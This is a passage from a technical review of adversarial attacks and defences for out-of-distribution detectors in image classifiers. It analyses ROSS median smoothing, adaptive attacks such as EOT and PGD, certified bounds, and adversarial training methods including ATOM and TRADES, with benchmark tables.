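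All these figures may overstate robustness, because Stoica and colleagues aimed their standard attacks at the base score, not the score after ODIN's or PRO's own steps. An attacker who knows about PRO could look for an OOD image whose score stays high throughout PRO's search, not just at the start. A tester can use BPDA to get a gradient through the signed steps inside both detectors, for example by recomputing the detector's perturbation at each attack step and treating it as a constant.

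## Scores taken over random noise: median smoothing and ROSS

ODIN and PRO use a gradient to change an image before scoring it. ROSS instead adds random noise, which has no preferred direction. It scores many noisy copies of each image, then combines the median score with a measure of how much the scores vary. Stoica and colleagues argue that this score favours neither attacks that raise scores nor attacks that lower them, and they base their claim of symmetric robustness on that argument.

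### From 25 noisy copies to one score

ROSS is post-hoc and can use any base score, such as MSP, energy, GEN or fDBD. It processes each image in four steps:

1. Make 25 copies of the image and add fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each.
2. Compute the base score of every copy and take the median, S_med.
3. Compute the distance of each score from S_med. The median of these distances is the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is large when the score is unstable.
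4. If S_med is above a gate S₉₅, add a bonus that grows as the MAD shrinks.

The published formula is

S_ROSS = min(S₉₅, S_med) + Δ · (1 + λ / MAD), where Δ = max(0, S_med − S₉₅)

Since min(S₉₅, S_med) and Δ always add up to S_med, this is the same as

S_ROSS = S_med + λ · Δ / MAD

The gate is the 5th percentile of S_med on held-out ID images, so about 95% of ID images pass it. The weight λ is usually 0.05.

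The bonus is based on the hypothesis that noise changes the scores of OOD images more than those of ID images. The gate prevents some far-OOD images, whose low scores hardly change under noise, from receiving a large bonus.

The table gives a worked example for one ID image and one OOD image, with invented GEN scores, a gate of −0.85 and five copies instead of 25.

| | ID image | OOD image |
|---|---|---|
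| Scores of the copies | −0.60, −0.40, −0.35, −0.32, −0.30 | −1.10, −0.75, −0.35, −0.15, −0.05 |
| Median | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Sorted distances from the median | 0, 0.03, 0.05, 0.05, 0.25 | 0, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.75 |
| MAD | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Δ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bonus, 0.05 · Δ / MAD | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| ROSS score | 0.15 | −0.27 |

The two images have equal medians, so median smoothing alone can't separate them, but ROSS can. An image with a median of −1.10 would fall below the gate and keep that score, however stable it was.

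### What the bonus adds on unaltered images

Stoica and colleagues compare ROSS with its parts. The table gives AUROCs in percent, averaged over the OOD sets, with no attack.

| ID set | Base score | Median | MAD | Median / MAD | ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | GEN | 83.73 | 70.45 | 39.02 | 84.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | MSP | 84.25 | 82.28 | 83.26 | 84.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy | 87.49 | 83.06 | 74.58 | 84.42 |
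| CIFAR-10 | fDBD | 86.79 | 75.60 | 80.75 | 86.64 |
| CIFAR-100 | GEN | 69.85 | 34.35 | 71.03 | 69.83 |
| ImageNet | GEN | 84.18 | 38.44 | 71.57 | 84.21 |

They conclude that both parts are critical, but the median accounts for nearly all of the gain in AUROC. The bonus raises AUROC by one point for GEN on CIFAR-10, lowers it by three points for energy and barely changes it elsewhere.

The ratio of median to MAD does badly with GEN on CIFAR-10, probably because GEN scores are negative. Dividing a negative score by a small MAD makes it more negative, so stable images get lower scores. In the example above, the ID image would get −7 and the OOD image −1.2. On CIFAR-100, OOD images tend to be the stable ones, so lowering the scores of stable images helps, and the ratio has the highest AUROC of the four. The ratio is therefore a poor baseline for showing that ROSS combines the two signals well.

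The bonus looks more useful when measured by FPR95, which falls from 53.79% with the median to 45.77% with ROSS for GEN on CIFAR-10. But this gain depends on where the operator sets the threshold. An image whose median exceeds S₉₅ has a ROSS score above S₉₅, and any other image keeps its median as its score. ROSS and the median therefore make the same decisions at any threshold of S₉₅ or lower. An operator who wants to accept 95% of ID images would gain nothing from the bonus, apart from the effect of small differences between the validation and test images.

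This also suggests that the paper treats OOD as the positive class in FPR95, as newer versions of OpenOOD do. The two FPR95 values would be almost equal if ID were the positive class, but with OOD as positive, the threshold can be well above S₉₅, where the bonus can change decisions. If the paper does treat OOD as positive, ROSS wrongly rejects 45.77% of ID images.

Noise also lowers AUROC on unaltered images. Stoica and colleagues don't report the clean AUROC of plain GEN, but Chen and colleagues measured 90.30% for it on CIFAR-10 with the same six OOD sets. ROSS-GEN is 5.6 points lower. The ROSS versions of MSP and energy are also about 5.6 points below Chen and colleagues' figures for the plain scores.

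The extra computation is a smaller concern. A graphics processor can score all 25 copies in one batch, and in the paper's test ROSS took 11.43 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9.6 for plain MSP.

### Results under attack

The next table gives AUROCs in percent for the score-lowering attack, then the score-raising attack.

| ID set | Detector | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
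| CIFAR-10 | ROSS-MSP | 77.65 / 77.65 | 69.71 / 69.98 | 52.29 / 52.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | ROSS-Energy | 78.01 / 80.57 | 71.48 / 69.96 | 56.99 / 51.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | ROSS-GEN | 78.75 / 78.78 | 71.95 / 71.62 | 56.85 / 54.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | ROSS-fDBD | 80.98 / 81.02 | 74.34 / 74.58 | 59.10 / 58.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | ROSS-MSP | 60.73 / 61.12 | 52.73 / 52.84 | 38.00 / 37.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | ROSS-Energy | 62.96 / 63.96 | 56.44 / 57.56 | 43.78 / 43.92 |
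| CIFAR-100 | ROSS-GEN | 63.24 / 64.19 | 56.66 / 57.69 | 43.73 / 43.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | ROSS-fDBD | 64.47 / 65.42 | 57.13 / 58.48 | 42.59 / 44.72 |

With ROSS, the gap between the two attacks is 5.8 points for energy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and below 2.6 points everywhere else. Undefended detectors had gaps of 7 to 28 points on CIFAR-10. ROSS narrows the gap there because it helps most against the attack that did the most damage to the undefended detector. At 4/255, for example, it raises GEN's AUROC by 20 points under the score-lowering attack and by 48 under the score-raising attack.

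The floor is high enough to be useful in only some of these tests. On CIFAR-10 it is about 78% to 81% at 2/255 and 70% to 74% at 4/255, but it drops to 51% to 59% at 8/255. On CIFAR-100 it is below 58% at 4/255 and below chance at 8/255. ROSS therefore meets the definition of symmetric robustness on CIFAR-10 at the two smaller budgets, if the attacks are strong enough.

The abstract reports improvements of up to 40 AUROC points over earlier methods. ROSS improves on PRO by about that much only at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, fDBD rises from 19.62% with PRO to 58.81% with ROSS under the raising attack. On CIFAR-100, GEN rises from 3.93% to 43.94%, which is still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

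Stoica and colleagues never attack the median without the bonus, so we can't tell from their results how much of the robustness comes from the stability measure, the new part of the method. At a threshold of S₉₅, however, none of the robustness can come from this measure.

### Symmetry depends on the noise level

ROSS never follows a gradient, whatever the size of its noise. If that were enough for symmetry, ROSS would be symmetric at every noise level. The supplement to the paper reports these AUROCs for ROSS-GEN on CIFAR-10:

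| Noise | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.15 | 79.34 / 77.65 | 65.98 / 55.65 | 44.82 / 18.94 |
| 0.05 | 89.55 | 80.69 / 79.34 | 71.11 / 66.65 | 54.90 / 43.85 |
| 0.1 | 84.72 | 78.75 / 78.78 | 71.95 / 71.62 | 56.85 / 54.32 |
| 0.25 | 58.84 | 58.87 / 57.71 | 57.41 / 57.21 | 55.80 / 50.46 |

At 8/255, the gap is 26 points with noise of 0.025, slightly larger than undefended GEN's 22.5 points in the same test. With noise of 0.1, it falls to 2.5 points. Symmetry therefore depends on using enough noise for the attack, and at 0.1 both results are close to chance.

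With noise of 0.25, the attack barely affects the detector, but the detector performs poorly even without an attack, with an AUROC of only 58.84%. An operator who expects attacks of no more than 2/255 would do better with noise of 0.05 than with the recommended 0.1, since it gives a higher AUROC both without an attack and under either attack.

The number of copies matters much less than the noise. At 4/255, going from five copies to 100 raises ROSS-GEN's AUROCs from 71.63% to 71.95% and from 72.39% to 73.27%.

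Stoica and colleagues don't say whether the noise's standard deviation of 0.1 applies to pixel values between 0 and 1 or to normalised values, so it is unclear how large the noise is relative to the attack. The standard deviation per pixel value is about 25/255 in the first case and about 6/255 in the second.

The second reading seems more likely. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, a 2022 study of defences that randomly alter their inputs, reports in its supplement that a CIFAR-10 classifier not trained on noise labelled only 23.4% of images correctly with noise of 0.12 on the 0-to-1 scale. A classifier with accuracy that low would be unlikely to support a detection AUROC of 84.72% with noise of 0.1. This is only indirect evidence, though, because the networks differ.

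### Perturbations made for the undefended score

The main attacks on ROSS take 40 PGD steps along the gradient of the base score, computed on the image without noise. This gradient leaves out the noisy copies, the median and the bonus, so the experiment in effect tests whether perturbations made for the undefended detector still work under random noise. Showing robustness requires attacks that search for perturbations that work despite the noise.

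The paper justifies the choice by arguing from robust statistics that a median resists extreme values. It does when an attacker controls only a minority of the values. With 25 scores, changing 12 of them arbitrarily can't push the median outside the range of the other 13. But the attacker changes the image before ROSS copies it, so all 25 copies contain the perturbation.

Stoica and colleagues report an adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, using EOT with N = 5. It was weaker than the standard attack, leaving ROSS's AUROC about 3 points higher. They don't give the base score, the direction of the attack or the number of steps. These details matter because, as *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) warns, subtle differences in implementation can decide whether an attack is effective. When an adaptive attack does worse than plain PGD, the most likely explanation is poor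 optimisation.

The paper gives two reasons to trust the standard attack. One is that the base score gives a precise gradient, while EOT relies on noisy estimates. This reason holds when the noise is too small to change the score much. But ROSS needs noise large enough to disrupt the attacker's perturbation, and at that level the gradient on the clean image may be a poor guide to how the score changes on the noisy copies.

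Their other reason is that EOT has no advantage over standard PGD unless the noise is at least 0.5, a finding they attribute to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022). This is only partly right. Gao and colleagues did find that EOT is often unnecessary. With a single random draw per step, they achieved success rates of at least 96.1% against five defences that earlier researchers had broken with EOT.

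But Gao and colleagues' attack without EOT still includes the defence. Each PGD step draws new noise and computes the gradient through the noisy image, which averages out some of the randomness over many steps. The standard attack on ROSS contains no noise. They also needed between 200 and 40,000 steps for those five defences, and often a smaller step size, whereas the attack on ROSS used 40 steps.

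The figure of 0.5 was the larger of two noise levels in one ImageNet experiment on classifiers trained with noise, so it isn't a measured threshold either. At that level, EOT did better than plain PGD for the same number of gradient computations. EOT with 100 steps and ten draws per step succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for PGD with 1,000 steps and one draw per step. At 0.25, plain PGD did well if it ran for long enough.

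Tests of other randomised defences suggest that five draws may be too few:

- *DRIFT* (2025) reports that increasing the draws per step from 5 to 20 lowered a defence's accuracy under attack by about 19 points at 4/255 and 8/255.
- *Stochastic Security* (2020) puts the usual number of draws at around 10 to 30.
- In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a noise-based CIFAR-10 defence kept an accuracy of about 40% or more when the attacker optimised for one noisy pass, but fell to 0% when the attacker optimised for many.

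However, EOT doesn't always help. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) also found it no stronger than PGD against a noise-based classifier, and backed up the result with 1,000-step attacks, ten random restarts, transfer attacks and the gradient-free Square attack. Stoica and colleagues say black-box attacks couldn't reliably degrade ROSS at budgets up to 8/255, but give no figures.

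ROSS's use of a median may have weakened the adaptive attack. EOT, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes it, works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. But the median of 25 scores is the score of one copy, so its gradient comes from that copy alone and is as noisy as a single draw. An attacker would do better to raise or lower the average base score over many fresh noisy copies, which gives a smoother gradient and should usually move the median in the same direction. Starting this attack from the standard PGD perturbation would be a much better test of ROSS.

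### Robustness that comes from errors

Gao and colleagues also doubt that random preprocessing makes a classifier inherently robust. They argue that it helps mainly because the classifier hasn't adapted to the altered inputs, and that the protection weakens once training makes the classifier accurate on them.

They show this with a classifier that separates two groups of numbers, centred on −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker may move any number by 1. The defence adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, which also shifts the numbers by 1 on average.

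| Classifier | Accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% |
| Noise, same decision boundary | 71.1% | 70.4% |
| Noise, boundary adjusted to it | 76.0% | 65.8% |
| Adjusted boundary and a vote over many noisy copies | 84.1% | 59.4% |

The defence is more robust because it makes the classifier less accurate, and this robustness disappears when the vote restores the accuracy. On CIFAR-10 images with noise of 0.25, training on the noise raised accuracy from 14.7% to 77.9%, while the success rate of a targeted attack rose from 1.1% to 29.5%.

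The classifiers behind ROSS weren't trained on noise either, and ROSS is least accurate at its most attack-resistant setting, noise of 0.25. Fine-tuning the classifiers on noisy images would probably improve ROSS's clean AUROC. It's unclear whether this would also make ROSS easier to attack, since Gao and colleagues studied classification rather than OOD detection.

### Whether a confident OOD image can earn the bonus

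The gate withholds the bonus from images with low scores, but not from an OOD image with a high and stable score, which a successful score-raising attack would ideally produce.

With MSP as the base score and a gate of 0.5, an ID image with a median of 0.99 and a MAD of 0.01 gets a bonus of 0.05 × 0.49 / 0.01, or 2.45. An OOD image that an attacker has pushed to a median of 0.9999 with a MAD of 0.0001 gets a bonus of about 250. If more than half of the copies' scores round to exactly 1, the MAD is zero and the published formula doesn't define the bonus.

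An attacker wouldn't need to target the MAD separately, at least for MSP and GEN. Both scores have an upper limit, so pushing the scores of all the noisy copies towards it also brings them closer together. Energy has no upper limit, so the noisy copies' energy scores can all be high and still vary.

Some evidence suggests that attacks can create this kind of stability. An earlier defence flagged images that were unusually stable under Gaussian noise, because images perturbed by PGD tended to be. According to the supplement to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, attackers then added the response to noise to their objective and defeated the defence on all 1,000 ImageNet images tested. They could therefore control how stable an image was. Both results concern attacks on a classifier, so they don't prove that such attacks would work on ROSS.

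Some OOD images are stable without any attack. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, MNIST digits usually have a lower MAD than ID images, and ranking images by stability gives an AUROC of only 18.15%. Increasing λ from 0.005 to 0.1 makes the bonus larger and reduces ROSS-GEN's AUROC against MNIST from 71.95% to 63.80%, evidently because enough digits pass the gate and receive the bonus.

The standard attacks don't show how often attacked images keep their raised scores under noise. With noise of 0.1, ROSS keeps much of its AUROC on CIFAR-10 at small attack budgets, so many of the raised scores must fall when ROSS adds noise. With noise of 0.025 and a budget of 8/255, AUROC drops to 18.94%, so attacked OOD images usually score higher than ID images. An attack that raises the average score over noisy copies would show whether more noise prevents this or only defeats perturbations made without noise.

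### What median smoothing guarantees

Median smoothing has a mathematical guarantee against every attack that changes the input by no more than a set l2 distance. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) derived it in *Detection as Regression* for object detectors, which draw boxes around the things in an image. They used the median because the corresponding guarantee for the mean depends on the range of possible scores and gives no useful bound when that range is unlimited, as it is for energy.

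Let f be the base score and G Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Choose any cut-off t, and let q(x) be the probability that a noisy copy scores at or below it:

q(x) = P(f(x + G) ≤ t)

A perturbation δ moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ. The two clouds of noisy images overlap, so q can't change arbitrarily. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, then for any f

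|Φ⁻¹(q(x + δ)) − Φ⁻¹(q(x))| ≤ ‖δ‖₂ / σ

The worst case is a flat boundary between copies that score above t and copies that score below it, with δ pointing straight across.

Now suppose that the perturbation's l2 norm equals σ, and set t to the 84th percentile of the clean image's noisy scores. Since Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1, the perturbation can reduce q from 0.84 to no less than Φ(0), or 0.5. At least half of the perturbed image's noisy copies therefore still score at or below t, and so does their median. The same argument in the other direction gives a lower limit at the 16th percentile. For a general l2 budget r, the new median lies between the clean image's percentiles

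Φ(−r / σ) and Φ(r / σ)

This guarantee limits both attacks to the same change in rank, but the scores at those ranks needn't be equally far from the median. If an image's noisy MSP scores have a median of 0.99, a 16th percentile of 0.60 and an 84th percentile of 0.999, an attacker may be able to lower the median a long way but can hardly raise it.

For ROSS at a threshold of S₉₅ or lower, a guarantee on the median would cover the detector's decision, because the bonus can't change it there. The difficulty is the size of the budget. Changing each of a CIFAR image's 3,072 intensities by 2/255 gives an l2 norm of

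√3072 × 2/255 = 0.43

With noise of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, r / σ is 4.3. The guarantee then keeps the attacked median between the score that about one noisy copy in 100,000 falls below and the score that about one in 100,000 exceeds. This range is so wide that the guarantee rules out almost nothing. If the noise applies to normalised values, r / σ is about 17 and the guarantee is even weaker.

Chiang and colleagues used a much smaller ratio. Their l2 budget of 0.36 divided by their noise of 0.25 is 1.44, so the limits were roughly the 7th and 93rd percentiles, which they estimated from 2,000 noisy copies of each image. Even so, smoothing reduced their YOLOv3 detector's average precision, a standard accuracy measure for object detection, from 48.66% to 31.93%, and they could guarantee only 4.21%. They put a denoiser in front of the detector because it hadn't been trained on noise. Without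 the denoiser, average precision dropped by a further 20 points on average. ROSS has no denoiser, which may explain part of its loss on unaltered images.

The guarantee can allow for a much larger drop in performance than real attacks cause. When Chiang and colleagues attacked their smoothed detector with 20 PGD steps and five noisy copies per step, recall fell by only 1.1%. They concluded that the bound was probably loose, but the small drop could also be the result of a weak attack.

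With only 25 copies, ROSS could make little use of the guarantee, even for tiny perturbations. With 95% confidence, the lowest of 25 scores is below the true 11th percentile, but this doesn't hold for much lower percentiles. That supports a ratio r / σ of about 1.2. At noise of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, this ratio corresponds to changing every intensity by about 0.56/255, less than a third of the smallest budget in the attack tests.

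## Adversarial training against one direction

Unlike ODIN, PRO and ROSS, adversarial training changes the classifier's weights. During training, a developer can perturb the ID images, the outliers or both, and the choice affects which attacks the detector withstands.

### An inner attack and an outer fit

The standard adversarial training loss is

L = E[max CE(f(x + δ), y)], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

In each training step, PGD first searches for the perturbation of each image in the batch that most increases its cross-entropy loss. The optimiser then holds these perturbations fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The next batch needs new perturbations because the weights have changed. This is slow because the ten PGD steps that Lyons Keenan and colleagues use require ten extra gradient computations per update.

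Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into two parts. The natural error covers images that it gets wrong without an attack, and the boundary error covers images that it gets right until an attack changes the label. Their method, TRADES, has a loss term for each:

L = E[CE(f(x), y) + β · max KL(f(x), f(x + δ))]

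Suppose an attack changes a classifier's output from the probabilities 0.976, 0.018, 0.007 to 0.665, 0.245, 0.090, and the first class is correct. The standard loss is −log 0.665, or 0.41. TRADES adds the clean loss of 0.02 to β times the divergence between the two outputs. The divergence is 0.31, so with β = 6 the total is about 1.9.

Making a classifier robust usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that this trade-off exists in a simple setting. The TRADES classifiers that Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained correctly labelled 80.57% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 47.98% under AutoAttack at 8/255.

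### Attacking only the outliers

Hein and colleagues called their defence adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET). Its loss is

L = E[CE(f(x), y)] + λ · E[max log maxₖ pₖ(z + δ)]

The first term uses unaltered ID images, and the second applies their score-raising attack to noise images z. Half of the noise images were training images with shuffled pixels, and the other half were uniform noise. Hein and colleagues blurred both kinds.

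They also trained a classifier on the same noise without attacking it. The table gives AUROCs in percent with CIFAR-10 as the ID set.

| OOD images | Standard training | Unattacked noise | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Attacked noise | 3.5 | 3.2 | 99.9 |
| SVHN | 85.0 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 85.2 |

Training on unattacked noise made the classifier uncertain about noise but did not protect it against attacked noise. Neither kind of training noise helped against CIFAR-100, so the training outliers need to look more like real photographs.

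ACET also reduced the classifier's confidence on perturbed ID images. After an attack on the classifier with a budget of 0.1 (about 26/255), mean confidence was 1.000 with standard training and 0.633 with ACET. Hein and colleagues count this as a benefit because it makes the images easier to flag, but it also means that a detector intended to accept perturbed ID images could wrongly reject them.

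### ATOM's extra class and outlier mining

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, replaced the noise with natural images and gave outliers their own class, K + 1:

L = E[CE(f(x), y)] + λ · E[max CE(f(x′ + δ), K + 1)]

The inner attack raises the detection score by lowering the probability of the outlier class. It takes five PGD steps with a budget of 8/255. It perturbs only half of each batch of outliers so that the classifier also learns from unaltered ones.

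Most outliers soon become too easy to teach the classifier much, so ATOM selects new ones before each epoch:

1. Draw 400,000 images at random from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web images.
2. Sort them by the current classifier's outlier probability, lowest first.
3. Skip a fraction q of them and train on the next 100,000.

The images at the top of the list are the hardest, but some may be ID images, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are labelled subsets of the same collection. Chen and colleagues therefore skip the first 50,000 images for CIFAR-10 and the first 200,000 for CIFAR-100. With SVHN as the ID set, where this overlap doesn't arise, skipping none worked best.

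The next table gives AUROCs in percent, averaged over six OOD sets, without an attack and then with OOD scores raised at 8/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked outliers, no mining | 99.11 / 68.64 | 89.62 / 58.84 |
| Mined outliers, no attack | 99.28 / 1.22 | 92.61 / 0.76 |
| ATOM | 99.20 / 88.94 | 93.06 / 88.03 |

Combining mining with attacks gives much more robustness than attacks alone, and mining alone gives none. Chen and colleagues also retrained ACET with natural outliers, and it reached 78.05% under the same attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.34% for ordinary outlier exposure. Small differences between methods mean little here because they ran each experiment once and the results are sensitive to q. Skipping a quarter of the images instead of an eighth raised ATOM's AUROC under attack on CIFAR-10 from 88.94% to 94.83%.

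ATOM's formal goal covers attacks in only one direction. Chen and colleagues define false rejections on unaltered ID images, but false acceptances on OOD images under the worst allowed perturbation. Their experiments follow this definition and never test attacks that lower the scores of ID images.

### A two-dimensional model with four training regimes

TRADES has the opposite limitation. Both terms of its loss use only labelled ID images, so it sets no target for the classifier's output on outliers, perturbed or not.

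Lyons Keenan and colleagues use a toy model to argue that each kind of training protects only the side it attacks. Every input is a point (x, y) in the plane, and an attack can move each coordinate by up to 1.5. The training data fill four squares, each three units wide:

| Region | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | 0 to 3 | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| Class 1 | −3 to 0 | −4.5 to −1.5 |
| Outliers, upper left | −7 to −4 | 4 to 7 |
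| Outliers, lower right | 4 to 7 | −7 to −4 |

A small network with two hidden layers was trained in four ways. All four losses include cross-entropy on the two classes and outlier exposure on unattacked outliers, but they differ in where they add the TRADES divergence term. The detector accepts a point if its MSP is at least 0.9.

| Divergence term on | Lowering ID scores | Raising outlier scores |
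|---|---|---|
| Neither | Some attacks succeed | Some attacks succeed |
| ID points only | Withstands the attack | Some attacks succeed |
| Outliers only | Some attacks succeed | Withstands the attack |
| Both | Withstands the attack | Withstands the attack |

One-sided training can fail in this example. An attacker can move a class 0 point as far left as x = −1.5 and an upper-left outlier as far right as x = −2.5, so a vertical detection boundary between these values stops both attacks. If training attacks only ID points, a boundary at −3.5 also fits the data, because the unattacked outliers all lie to the left of −4. But an attacker can push an outlier from −4 across it. If training attacks only outliers, a boundary at −0.5 fits, but an attacker can push a class 0 point from 0 across it.

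The fourth network's detection boundary can't be quite perfect, although Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe its boundaries that way. Attacks can move points from both classes to the line y = 0, where the network has to switch classes. Because its probabilities change continuously, MSP must fall to 0.5 somewhere near that line, so the detector must reject a thin strip of perturbed ID points. This doesn't affect the contrast between the four regimes. A more important limitation is that the test outliers come from the same squares as the training outliers, so the test can't show whether robustness carries over to new kinds of OOD input.

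### ID-only training on real images

Lyons Keenan and colleagues then compared outlier exposure, ATOM and TRADES on CIFAR-10, using 40-step PGD attacks at 8/255. Each cell gives four AUROCs in percent: with no attack, with ID scores lowered, with OOD scores raised, and with both. The last row gives averages calculated from the rows above.

| OOD set | Outlier exposure | ATOM | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
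| CIFAR-100 | 90.63 / 0.37 / 0.18 / 0.01 | 91.39 / 3.33 / 49.76 / 0.11 | 71.74 / 57.33 / 58.60 / 44.45 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.97 / 7.34 / 0.46 / 0.01 | 97.31 / 6.30 / 61.50 / 0.06 | 76.95 / 62.52 / 64.14 / 49.21 |
| SVHN | 99.68 / 4.24 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 98.89 / 25.69 / 51.34 / 0.03 | 80.11 / 64.72 / 67.30 / 51.83 |
| Textures | 96.58 / 2.46 / 5.12 / 0.11 | 98.84 / 11.40 / 76.81 / 0.58 | 73.73 / 58.91 / 63.00 / 48.10 |
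| Places365 | 93.18 / 0.52 / 0.06 / 0.00 | 96.77 / 5.24 / 59.18 / 0.04 | 78.08 / 64.10 / 63.95 / 49.23 |
| MNIST | 99.35 / 2.97 / 0.01 / 0.00 | 97.15 / 4.85 / 89.15 / 2.38 | 51.55 / 38.31 / 45.93 / 33.55 |
| Average | 96.57 / 2.98 / 0.97 / 0.02 | 96.73 / 9.47 / 64.62 / 0.53 | 72.03 / 57.65 / 60.49 / 46.06 |

As the toy model predicts, ATOM has some robustness to attacks that raise OOD scores and almost none to attacks that lower ID scores. To lower an ID score, an attacker only has to move the image into the outlier class, and nothing in ATOM's training prevents that. Still, training on attacked outliers doesn't seem to have made ID images easier to reject, since ATOM does better than ordinary outlier exposure under the lowering attack on five of the six sets.

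ATOM's average of 64.62% under the raising attack is well below the 88.94% in its own paper. The two tests used different networks and OOD sets, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues used TIN-597 as their standard outlier set instead of 80 Million Tiny Images. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, the original paper reports 88.03%, while the retrained ATOM never exceeds 0.03%. The retrained ATOM also scores only 47.10% against unaltered Tiny ImageNet images, where ordinary outlier exposure reaches 99.98%. The CIFAR-100 retraining probably went wrong, so its result is weak evidence about the method.

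The TRADES results contradict the toy model. TRADES was trained without outliers, yet on five of the six sets it does slightly better when the attack raises OOD scores than when it lowers ID scores. The difference persists in averages over three training runs, which are 57.61% with ID scores lowered and 60.76% with OOD scores raised. The adversarially trained classifier that Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked also had a small gap.

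### Why the protection carries over

The toy network trained on attacked ID points also had unattacked outliers in its loss, whereas TRADES had none. Outlier exposure doesn't control how gradually the classifier's output changes between ID inputs and outliers, and a steep change gives an attacker more to exploit. The results for ordinary outlier exposure fit this explanation. Its AUROCs under attack average 2.98% and 0.97%, both lower than GEN's on the undefended classifiers that Stoica and colleagues tested at the same budget. Adding unattacked outliers to TRADES on CIFAR-10 would test the explanation directly, since it would reproduce the toy model's second regime on real images.

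Shared features are another likely reason. A convolutional network applies the same filters to every image, so training that makes these filters less sensitive to small changes in photographs of cats should also affect its response to house numbers. Tsipras and colleagues argue that robust classifiers learn fundamentally different features from standard ones, and that these features match the visible content of images better. In the table, raising OOD scores lowers TRADES's AUROC by between 10.7 and 14.1 points on every set except MNIST, where its clean AUROC is already close to chance. The drop is about the same for SVHN's digits as for CIFAR-100's photographs, so the protection isn't limited to images that resemble the training set.

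The TRADES loss may also help make a detector similarly robust to attacks in both directions. Its divergence term penalises any change in the output, including a rise in confidence. If the network ends up about equally stable on ID and OOD images, the two attacks shift scores by similar amounts and leave similar AUROCs. This is a conjecture, because nobody has measured these shifts for TRADES.

Despite the small gap, TRADES averages only 57.65% AUROC under the lowering attack, not far above chance. Its clean AUROC of 72.03% is about 18 points below that of GEN on a standard classifier with the same six OOD sets and no training outliers. ROSS-GEN has similar AUROCs under attack at 8/255, and its clean AUROC is almost 13 points higher than that of TRADES. But the evidence for TRADES is stronger, because the attack on it follows the gradient of the network that the detector uses, with no random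 noise to obscure it.

### One-step attacks on synthetic outliers

Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, attack outliers in training with a single gradient step. With S as the energy score, they replace each outlier x′ with

x′ + ε · sign(∇S(x′))

and then apply the usual outlier exposure loss. Their outliers are about 10,000 synthetic images from BigGAN, an image generator that they trained only on ID data. They use ε = 0.5. On the 0-to-1 pixel scale, that is half the full range, and on normalised images it is still about 32/255.

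The method improves detection on unaltered images and lowers classification accuracy by less than one point. The table gives AUROCs in percent for the energy score, averaged over eight OOD sets.

| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.8 | 84.4 |
| With random noise | 96.6 | 91.1 |
| With the gradient step | 96.8 | 93.7 |

Random noise accounts for most of the gain, especially on CIFAR-10. Two of the eight OOD sets are pure noise, which probably favours training on noisy outliers.

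Botschen and colleagues test robustness only against attacks that raise OOD scores, again with a single gradient step. The AUROC of their detector stayed above 50% at every budget up to 1. With ordinary outlier exposure, it fell below 50% on some OOD sets, but only at budgets above 0.75. The attack looks very weak, since 40 PGD steps at 8/255 cut the AUROC of outlier exposure to between 0% and 5.12% in the tests of Lyons Keenan and colleagues, although the two groups also used different networks and outliers. The attack of Botschen and colleagues increases the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, which doesn't match the energy score that their detector uses. An attack with several steps and a loss that matches the energy score might lower the AUROC much further.

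They also considered perturbing ID images during training to lower their detection scores, but dropped the idea because it significantly degraded performance. They report no test in which an attacker lowers ID scores.

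## Adversarial training against both directions

The toy model suggests that a detector withstands only the kind of attack used in its training. If so, the obvious remedy is to attack both ID images and outliers during training. ALOE, ATD and HALO all do this, with different losses. On CIFAR-10, their AUROC ranges from barely above chance to nearly 80% at the same attack budget.

### ALOE and RATIO

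Chen, Li and colleagues proposed ALOE, short for adversarial learning with inlier and outlier exposure, in the paper that introduced the score-lowering attack. Its loss is

L = E[max CE(f(x + δ), y)] + λ · E[max CE(f(x′ + δ), U)]

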